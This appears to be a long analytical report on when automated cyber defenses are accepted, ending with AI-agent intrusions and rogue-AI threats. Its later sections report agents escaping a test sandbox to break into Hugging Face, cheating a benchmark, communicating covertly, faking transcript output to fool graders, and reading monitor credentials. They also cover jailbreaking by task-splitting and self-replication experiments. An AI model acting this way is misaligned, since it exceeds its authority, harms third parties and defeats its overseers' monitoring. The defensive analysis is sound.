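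Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts at a European center six cases taken from its own alarms and asked whether each was a real security problem, and why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly. The sample is small and comes from one center. The analysts also knew someone was checking their answers, so they may have been more careful than at the end of a night shift.

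Security staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a serious problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, who think this is because people use the term differently. One of their own interviewees put false positives at 99% of alarms, but most of these were benign triggers, meaning the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. One furniture seller set off an alarm every time it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. An analyst who knows the customer can dismiss that alarm in seconds, but software that acted on it would block the sale.

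Human errors change the decision rule. Let *m* be the share of real attacks that the analyst dismisses, *D* the further damage that each of these does, *w* the share of false alarms that the analyst waves through, and *r* the cost of checking one alarm. The software should then act at once when

*p* × (*L* + *m* × *D*) + *r* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) × *C*

The factor 1 − *w* is there because automation adds harm only in cases where the analyst would have stopped the mistake. Take the company with only one administrator account, by day, where the threshold was 80%. If the analyst is wrong 17% of the time in both directions, as the overall result of Moosmann and colleagues might suggest, and a dismissed attack does a further $1.9 million of damage, the threshold falls to

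332,000 / (332,000 + 100,000 + 323,000) ≈ 44%

This leaves out the effort of checking, which is trivial compared with the harm of a ransomware attack but decisive for email. If checking a message is a greater burden than having it misfiled, nobody should check messages before the filter acts.

### Speed and volume as explanations

A need for speed was neither necessary nor sufficient for automation to be accepted. Speed is the usual justification, and it is correct for Phalanx and DDoS floods. But automatic email filtering is nearly universal, even though a filter could hold a message for several minutes without anyone minding. Fast worms needed a quick response more than any other threat, yet nobody built an internet-wide quarantine against them.

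Automatic response is also needed less often than advertisements suggest. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that the phrase "machine speed" applies to only a very small subset of attacks. The FBI takes the threat more seriously, and MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that in some recent automated intrusions attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. An analyst who is awake and allowed to act still has time to respond in such cases.

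Getting permission can be the slower part of a response. A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his company, which monitors other firms' networks, could notify customers but had no authority to cut off traffic. The FBI's campaign advises organizations to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency. Delegating authority in advance lowers *L* while leaving the action to a person.

Volume explains the acceptance of automatic email filtering better than the need for speed does, because every message adds to the work of checking. It explains much less about the other uses. Automation was accepted for Phalanx, which hardly ever fires, and for isolating infected computers, which any one company rarely does. Many security teams still read thousands of alerts a day by hand, despite the volume.

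### Accuracy and reversibility

Accuracy matters, but the thresholds above run from 5% to 91%, so a level that is ample for one use is far too low for another. High accuracy has also not always led to automatic action. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 known attacks with only 2 false positives, a precision of 99.7%. This exceeds the 99% that Microsoft requires before it isolates a computer, yet they presented the method as a way to direct analysts' limited attention to the right alerts. The results come from one company and may not hold elsewhere.

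Reversibility explains well why automation was accepted for quarantine and the junk folder, where a wrong action does little harm because someone can undo it. Point defense is an exception, since navies accept an irreversible action because a missile does enormous damage within seconds. An action may also be reversible in principle but slow to reverse in practice. McAfee's customers could restore svchost.exe, but only by visiting each computer. *C* therefore depends on the harm done before the repair is finished.

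### Vendors, liability and habit

A more cynical explanation is that vendors sell automation and leave customers to pay for its mistakes. License agreements commonly limit what a customer can claim, and McAfee offered in 2010 to pay for repairs but apparently not for lost business. US law also protects vendors from lawsuits by the makers of software they block. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Zango, an advertising software company, could not hold Kaspersky liable for blocking its programs, because the Communications Decency Act protects providers of filtering tools. In 2019 the same court denied that protection to a vendor accused of blocking a competitor's product for commercial advantage.

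Microsoft, though, sets a threshold of 99%, whereas a vendor that cared little about wrong actions would set a low one. Under the simple rule, 99% is right only if a wrong isolation does 99 times as much harm as an intruder would do during the wait, and isolating few laptops would do that much harm. Microsoft probably has its own reasons to be cautious, since a customer who is wrongly locked out knows that Microsoft is responsible, while one whose intruder got through cannot tell whether automatic isolation would have helped. Vendors' incentives thus seem to explain where they set the threshold better than why customers accept automation at all.

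Habit and default settings affect acceptance. Many customers never chose automatic response, because Microsoft enabled it for them, and small companies have nobody to choose otherwise. But people reject defaults when they notice the drawbacks. Some users patched Windows XP to remove its default limit on connection attempts, and Target's staff switched off a function that they had paid for. Automatic quarantine, by contrast, has stayed in use after several disasters, which suggests that customers still found it worth having.

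### Striking back at attackers' machines

A company may block an attacker at the edge of its own network but may not break into the attacker's computer in return. Lawfare describes this kind of retaliation as the traditional hack back. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits it, because the law forbids accessing a computer without authorization and makes no exception for victims.

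The journal article *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* (2023) presents both sides of the debate over letting companies hack back. Supporters argue that the government is often unwilling or unable to help, while critics fear a "cyber Wild West". The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have given companies a defense against charges under the CFAA. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced it in 2017, and it was reintroduced in 2019, but according to The Cipher Brief neither version received a floor vote. Stener, in *Delegating Hacking Back*, says the bills failed because of concerns about attribution (establishing who is behind an attack), foreign policy and immunity. The 2019 text, as quoted by Verdict, reserved active defense techniques for "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution".

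Attribution adds a second condition to *p*. Filtering a flood is correct if the traffic is hostile, but striking back is correct only if the machine sending it also belongs to the attacker. If the traffic is hostile with a probability of 99.9% but only one such machine in ten belongs to an attacker, *p* is about 10%. For a botnet of hijacked household devices, *p* is close to zero, since nearly all the owners are victims. *L* is small, because a defender who has already blocked the attack loses little while a person decides what to do next.

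The legal boundary roughly follows the same reasoning. Some companies plant beacons in their files that report where the files are if a thief opens them. John Carlin, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, considers these beacons a legal gray area, but thinks a beacon that causes damage looks much more like hacking back.

The US government relaxed the ban in 2026 but kept people in charge of every operation. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve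 an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to an armed attack. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it. The memorandum encourages automation, but only to streamline the program's administration.

Some of the old objections remain. The memorandum assumes that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. This lowers the standard of proof where a mistake could do the most diplomatic damage. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) warns that participants could still face lawsuits under the CFAA and prosecution abroad. A hosting provider whose machines lie between the company and its target may learn of an operation only when something breaks. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive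 cyber program* (2026) reports that, as of October 15, the government had not yet settled how it would pay or protect the companies.

### MonsterMind

In August 2014, Wired published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), described a program called MonsterMind. It would search internet traffic for the beginnings of foreign attacks, block them, and then counterattack automatically. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* calls it a secret plan that risked starting a war by accident. The public account comes from Snowden and doesn't establish that the NSA ever used the program.

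The passage from Wired reproduced in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden* distinguishes automatic blocking from automatic counterattack. Programs that detected and blocked attacks at the point of entry had existed for decades. Snowden objected to the counterattack because, he said, attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries and can fake its origin. Anyone able to fake the origin of an attack could choose whom the NSA attacked.

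Point defense does not counterattack. Phalanx destroys the missile and leaves the launcher alone, and the Pentagon's local-defense rule covers only the interception of attacks. Blocking hostile traffic is like shooting down the missile, whereas MonsterMind's counterattack would have been like firing at whichever country the missile seemed to come from. The plan lacked reliable attribution, a way to undo mistakes and any right to act on the machines it would have hit. Urgency could not justify the counterattack either, because blocking would already have stopped the attack.

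### Industrial control systems

Home computers install security updates automatically, but the computers that run factories, pipelines and power stations generally do not. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* (2022) notes that even in ordinary offices, patching takes resources and can make systems less available. In a plant, a restart at the wrong moment can stop production or disable a safety function. Julia O'Toole, a security executive quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, says that security programs for such systems must put availability, safety and the environment first.

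Operators therefore patch on a schedule. LMU's teaching notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), schedule a patch for the next maintenance window even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. They recommend first checking whether the equipment's manufacturer has tested the patch, and they include a step for restoring the old version. Claroty, which sells security for industrial systems, summarizes the official US guidance as testing updates in a sandbox and using compensating controls, such as a firewall, to protect against the flaw in the meantime.

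The decision rule applies to patching if *p* is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw before the next maintenance window. Suppose an attack would cost $2 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in that time, so waiting costs $2,000 on average. If an unattended patch has a 1% chance of stopping a plant that earns $500,000 a day, and the repair takes a day, patching at once costs $5,000 on average, so waiting is cheaper. If the chance of attack rises to 1%, waiting costs $20,000 and makes sense only if a firewall or similar protection has reduced the risk. In most cases patching is not urgent, and a mistake made by an unattended patch is expensive to recover from.

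### The conditions

Few accepted uses meet all of the following conditions completely, but the refused ones each fail at least two.

1. Waiting for a person costs more than acting wrongly, either because the attack does serious damage before anyone could decide, or because there are too many decisions for people to make with care. Striking back and most industrial patching fail here.
2. The defense recognizes attacks reliably enough for the costs involved, and an attacker cannot easily fake the evidence. A flood filter may need only a 5% chance of being right, while the automatic disabling of a company's only administrator may need 80%.
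3. A wrong action does little harm, or somebody can undo it before the harm grows. Point defense is the exception, and crews compensate by using the automatic mode only where harmless targets are rare.
4. The defense acts on the owner's property, or on what arrives there, with the owner's consent. MonsterMind's counterattack would have failed this condition, as did Welchia, the worm that repaired strangers' computers.
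5. Someone notices mistakes soon and can stop the system. Flood filters and mail filters meet this only partly, because a visitor or sender whom they wrongly block may never complain to anyone who can correct the error.
6. A limit applies to how much the defense can do before a person looks. Vendors often added such limits, including staged updates, only after a failure, and Defender had no effective one when it disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's test network.

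## Intrusions run by AI agents: speed, visibility and what stopped them

Automatic blocking was developed against traffic floods, malware and human intruders. Since 2025, AI agents have also broken into computer networks, sometimes for spies or criminals and sometimes without anybody's permission during tests at AI companies. The public record is short, and most of it comes from the victims or from the companies whose models carried out the intrusions. Some accounts are detailed enough to work out how long an intrusion lasted, when it first became visible and how long the defenders took to act.

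### Agents working for people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. It believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the campaign and had broken into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing a client's defenses.

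Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 by monitoring its own service. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations. It wrote little about whether the targets' own defenses blocked anything. Banning an account at the model's provider resembles disabling a user account, except that it cuts off attacks on every target at once. It doesn't work if the attacker runs the model on his own computers or rents it from a company that doesn't monitor its use.

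Faster blocking would have made little difference in a second case. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an anonymous wiki, describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the breach after recovering some of the attacker's materials. In an intrusion that long, responding within a day works almost as well as responding within a minute, provided that somebody notices the intrusion.

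An intrusion on May 10, 2026 left defenders much less time. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker enter through a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The attacker took two sets of cloud credentials from the machine, used them from 11 network addresses, and copied a database in under an hour. Sysdig called everything after the break-in "AI-agent-led".

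Few security teams could reliably respond within an hour at night or on a weekend, so cutting off the machine automatically might have saved the database. Blocking any address that sent too many odd requests would have worked less well, because each of the 11 addresses carried only part of the activity. The identification of the attacker is also an inference, and Zero Hunt claims only that the case looks like the first of its kind.

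### A weekend inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others, during an unrelated test. OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model not meant for release. The internal model did most of the damage.

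The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages, a product called Artifactory, and escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it. They then found access tokens, which work like passwords, left exposed on the web by Hugging Face users. The agents used the tokens to attack Hugging Face because it was likely to hold ExploitGym's data and solutions.

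Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday, July 9 and 14:14 on Monday, July 13. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half of those days, according to Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

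The table combines times from OpenAI's August 26 technical report with times from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A cluster is a group of servers that administrators manage as one.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Hours from the first command |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, 04:38 | Made a server disclose secrets by giving it a specially prepared dataset | −11.5 |
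| July 11, 05:04 | Shared working Hugging Face credentials with one another | −11.1 |
| July 11, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| July 11, 19:53 | Took full control of a machine | 3.8 |
| July 11, 21:23 | Connected that machine to the company's private network | 5.3 |
| July 11, 22:43 | Gained administrator rights over several clusters | 6.6 |
| July 12, 17:28 | Copied a private benchmark file to OpenAI's test environment | 25.4 |
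| July 13, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code | 32.7 |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 46.1 |

OpenAI says the same escalation took "under 13 hours". By either account, a responder who arrived 15 minutes after the first command would have had more than six hours before the agents controlled whole clusters, and one who arrived after two hours would probably still have been soon enough.

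Cutting off a single server would not have ended the attack, though. The agents had held working credentials for 11 hours by then, and they went on to run commands on 41 servers. Somebody would also have had to revoke the stolen credentials and close the flaw. Defender left a similar gap in the laboratory tests of automatic isolation.

Staff ended the intrusion on Monday. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the last commands at 13:37 and the final record at 14:14, after the security team had cut off access. Earlier that day the agents had installed a program that restarted itself in each new environment, and had tried to get around blocks on outgoing connections. So some automatic restriction was in place, but it took effect long after the agents had copied what they wanted.

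The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. Hugging Face found that they had opened five datasets connected with the benchmarks but had not altered any public model or dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee also told Fortune that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. A defense that waited for deletions or encryption, the usual signs of ransomware, would not have been triggered.

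### Alarms without urgency

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. However, according to noze's summary of the later reconstruction, several layers of monitoring had produced signals, but neither people nor software raised their severity as they should have. As a result, the signals were not connected while the attack was under way.

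The disclosure does not give the hour of the first alarm, so the delay between alarm and response can't be calculated. It was at most 57.6 hours, the time from the first exposure of secrets on Saturday morning to the last recorded action on Monday. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a severe signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the old system did not do so reliably on weekends.

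The company promised to bring a person in sooner and did not announce that software would isolate machines on its own. That was reasonable on the evidence of this case, since the agents needed hours to get from one server to the clusters. But automatic isolation might also have been justified here. The servers that process datasets do interchangeable work, so wrongly shutting one down would probably have delayed a few jobs, and under the decision rule for acting without waiting, weak evidence is enough when a mistake would do little harm.

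Fixed rules did worse than the monitoring. Hugging Face had a list of web addresses from which its servers could load data, but the list did not cover files on the servers, so the agents got around it. They sent their instructions and results through public services, such as text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face. A blocklist of suspicious addresses would not have helped, because these services have good reputations and many of the company's users need them.

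The agents also encoded what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A filter scanning outgoing traffic for secrets would presumably have missed the same three quarters.

Elastic, which sells detection software, claims that its existing rules already watch for the types of behavior the agents showed. It made this claim after the event, when it already knew what the agents had done. The claim is plausible, because the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the techniques as ordinary and only the speed and autonomy as new. The agents relied heavily on exposed credentials. According to noze, their largest gain in access came from an account that had mistakenly been given administrator rights. Setting that account's permissions correctly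 would have prevented this without a detector.

### The models that refused to read the logs

Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. At one minute each, this would have taken a person about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The company first gave the job to leading commercial models through their providers' online services, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

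In this exchange the safeguards were an automatic defense that produced a false positive, because they classified the request by its text and a log of an attack contains much the same text as an attack. Base rates may explain part of the caution. If few of the people who submit thousands of attack commands are investigating a break-in, a filter can block them all and still have high precision. The investigator is then blocked when each hour matters and, unlike someone whose email was wrongly filtered, cannot retrieve the request from a junk folder.

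Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers and says it finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A reader pointed out below the disclosure that a smaller company might not own enough computing power to do the same.

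Hugging Face noted that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy, while the investigators were. It did not yet know that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test so that the results would reflect everything the models could do. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but did not conclude that providers should drop such protections.

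### Twelve hundred agents

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many agents took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face had written of "an autonomous AI agent system", and for some weeks many accounts treated the intruder as a single agent. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning.

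About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated by creating folders in the package store and writing messages in the folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most had been assigned to exploit flaws that could not be exploited. They looked for ways to cheat, mainly by finding out how the scoring program worked.

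Some of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined the attack anyway. Nobody at OpenAI had authorized the break-in or knew of it for several days, so the agents at least acted beyond their developers' control, even if their aim was a test score. Whether that makes them a rogue AI depends on the definition. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Scientific American, denies that the system ran amok, because it did what it had been asked to do and cheated.

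An attack by so many agents comes in bursts. noze gives Hugging Face's count of recovered actions for each day:

| Day | Actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | 175 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | 79 |

The averages for the first and last days count only the hours between the first and last recorded actions. On July 11 the agents performed an action every 11 seconds on average, around the clock. A person could type that fast for a while, but not for a whole day. The numbers are probably too low, because they come from records that Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine the agents used as a base, and some agents may have worked by other routes.

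In principle, such bursts give an automatic defense good evidence of an intrusion. An account that makes hundreds of requests an hour through the night, most of which fail, is unlikely to belong to a person. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that agents change how many paths an attacker can test and how quickly the attacker can replace those that fail. Each failed attempt gives the defense another chance to detect the intrusion.

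High activity alone is not a reliable sign of an attack, because other programs are just as active. A backup script with an expired password also fails all night, and a company that uses AI agents for its own work will see legitimate bursts of activity every day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so high activity in its test environment was normal. An attacker could also slow the agents down. On July 10 they averaged less than one recorded action a minute, which would hardly stand out on a large network.

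Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had weakened before Hugging Face's staff expelled the remaining agents. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of July 12, for reasons the researchers could not determine. By that morning, all the coordinators they had identified were gone. Activity fell by about half that day, a day and a half before Hugging Face cut off access.

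### Agents that tampered with their records

A defense that relies on logs works only if the logs are accurate. Some of the agents developed a way to display one command in their record while running another, to hide how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed better disguised ones, partly because AI models had read most of the material.

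OpenAI's report is more reassuring. OpenAI found no attempt that had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who received transcripts containing false outputs. They add that an agent had to set up the deception with actions that remained visible in its transcript, so a monitor reading the whole transcript could still have caught it, though one reading only the later commands might have been fooled.

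According to both reports, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise reports that the independent assessment found the agents evaded automated checks and made less effort to avoid humans. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for exploiting their environment. Models trained against automatic graders may get practice in deceiving automatic judges, which include programs that block intruders.

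### Four signals at OpenAI

OpenAI could have stopped its agents long before Hugging Face did. It had more than six weeks to do so, compared with a weekend for Hugging Face. OpenAI's report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

| Signal | Response | The agents' activity after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI's report mentions no shutdown | Gained administrator rights over the package store on June 26 |
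| June 27: a monitoring tool reports a scan of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | Kept those rights for eight more days |
| July 5: an alert follows the failure of the package store | Staff take the store offline the same day, then rebuild it and restrict access | Reached the internet again on July 8 |
| July 19: an alert reports unusual activity by the package store's accounts | Staff begin to stop the runs after 5 hours and 34 minutes | Read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine |

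In June the alarm was correct, and the on-call staff who examined it found its source but let the run continue. Their reasoning is not public, but they may have taken the scan for part of the exercise, since hostile-looking activity seems normal in a test that asks agents to hack. An automatic rule that stopped any test whose agents scanned the internal network would have ended this run, but perhaps also many harmless ones.

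The agents drew a response in July because they used the package store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized administrator account and scripts that could run commands. Taking the service offline stopped the agents quickly, and responders repaired the flaws they had found. But nobody yet understood the cause well enough to correct it, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

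The alarm on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. At first it had no connection with Hugging Face. At 14:43 the agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 15:59 they broke out of their container, the isolated environment they were working in, and took control of the machine it ran on. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. Stopping them within one hour instead of five and a half would have prevented nearly everything the agents did after the alarm.

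An intruder could have used the monitoring tool's credentials to weaken the defense itself, as the ransomware attackers at the educational institution tried to do with Defender. OpenAI does not report that its agents did this. They did clean up by deleting some of the server processes they had created at 17:11.

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not learn until July 20 that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face recognized them. Before that, Hugging Face had not known whose model had attacked it. The agents had worked from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. An automatic counterattack, like the one Snowden described for MonsterMind, would have hit that customer.

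### Incidents at other companies

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also left their tests. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Logs that included the times of the first alarm and the response would also show how often a few minutes made a difference.

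### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to tests and training, where it had done little of this monitoring before. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alarms page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

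This combines per-incident approval with pre-delegated response. A person still looks at each alarm, but OpenAI decided in advance what happens when that person is unsure or asleep. Under the new rule, the test would stop unless the on-call staff found a reason to let it continue, which reverses the default in June.

If the rule had covered the alarm of July 19, and notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the decision another 30, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that staff could have stopped the tests at once, but OpenAI was still developing a tool to do that for all its tests.

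OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is limited evidence that the monitor would catch other intrusions, because OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behavior after it knew what had happened. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, and if most of the alarms were false, the security team would soon suffer from alert fatigue.

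Pausing a test does little harm, however. If an unnecessary pause did a hundredth as much harm as letting a real break-in continue, the decision rule would favor pausing whenever the chance of a real break-in exceeded about 1%. OpenAI also owns the machines, can restart a test later, and would notice a wrong pause at once. It could therefore accept many more false alarms than Hugging Face, whose customers use the servers it would have to shut down.

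## Which rogue AI threats automatic blocking could stop

OpenAI can easily pause its own tests, but an AI that had left its developer's machines would face other people's defenses, such as mail filters, virus scanners and DDoS protection. Engineers designed these to stop human attackers and simple programs, so how well they would work against the AI depends on what it did.

### What METR and RAND mean by a rogue AI

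*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, METR, November 2024) describes an AI that gets beyond its developer's control because somebody steals it, the developer publishes it, or it escapes. The AI then earns or steals money, pays for computing power to run more copies of itself, and hides from anyone who tries to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could get around identity checks with shell companies and hide in many small computing clusters.

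Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, starts at a much later stage. He calls an AI rogue if it operates outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend. He considers only cases in which such an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the continuity of the US government. He examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

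Automatic blocking could help in METR's scenario, because each step (a fraudulent email, a break-in, a payment for a server) involves a system that somebody could defend. Vermeer's scenario starts after those defenses have failed. He leaves out local measures such as dividing networks into segments or cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

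Neither scenario has happened. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate known techniques than about a rogue AI. Many defenses work the same way in both cases. A mail filter, for example, checks a message the same way whether a person or an AI chose the target.

The table compares six threats with the conditions under which people have accepted automatic defense. It lists stolen and rented servers separately because the evidence about them differs so much.

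| Threat | Waiting costs more than a mistake | Reliable evidence | Mistakes easy to undo | Defender's own property | Mistakes noticed | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from machines an AI controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mass phishing and malware | Yes, because of volume | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Copying to stolen servers | Often | Partly | Mostly | Server's owner only | Yes | Possible |
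| Copying to rented servers | Sometimes | Hardly any | Partly | Hosting company only | Yes | Possible |
| Intrusion with valid credentials | Sometimes | Weak | Depends on the account | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Misconduct inside the developer | Sometimes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion of people | Rarely | No | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Difficult |

### Floods and fraudulent mail

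Among rogue AI threats, DDoS floods are the best match for automatic blocking. An AI that controlled a botnet would send much the same packets as a human attacker using it, so a filter could recognize them from the same evidence. The filter would act on the defender's own network, harm few legitimate visitors and expire when the flood stopped.

An AI might still make a flood harder to filter by constantly changing the traffic pattern. If the pattern changed every 10 seconds and Cloudflare needed 3 seconds to filter each new one, the target could be overloaded for 3 seconds in every 10. But the attacker would need many patterns that no existing rule covers, and limiting the traffic from each sender would work against any pattern. A human attacker could try the same thing with a simple script.

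Rogue agents that behaved like a website's customers, searching the catalog and writing to the help desk, would be harder to block. A capable AI might pass the challenges that defenses send to suspicious visitors, and some harmless visitors are now AI agents doing tasks for their owners.

Mail filters would hinder the fraud in METR's scenario because they check the sending server as well as the text. An agent can write a convincing email posing as a supplier, but a newly registered domain has no reputation, and sending millions of messages from it would soon give it a bad one. The agent could avoid this by sending a few messages from hijacked accounts, where filters have the least evidence. Filters would therefore reduce the income from mass fraud much more than the income from careful fraud against a few companies. For those companies, a phone call to confirm new bank details is a better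 defense than a stricter filter.

### Copies on stolen and rented servers

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claimed that AI systems had already passed a "red line". The agent in that experiment succeeded 70% of the time, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that it had direct access to the machine it copied itself to.

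Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made the agent break in first. The target was a web application with one deliberate flaw that led to a password for the server. The agent then had to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the software to run it and its instructions, and get the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller open-weight Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33%.

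These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. A copy made by Opus 4.6 would therefore be less capable than Opus 4.6.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. No person intervened after the first instruction.

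The rates can be turned into a rough speed of spread. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds with probability *s*, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *s* an hour, so going from one copy to 1,000 takes

ln 1000 / ln(1 + *s*) hours

| Success per attempt | Average time until a copy makes another | Time from 1 copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 hours | 5 days |
| 33% | 3 hours | 24 hours |

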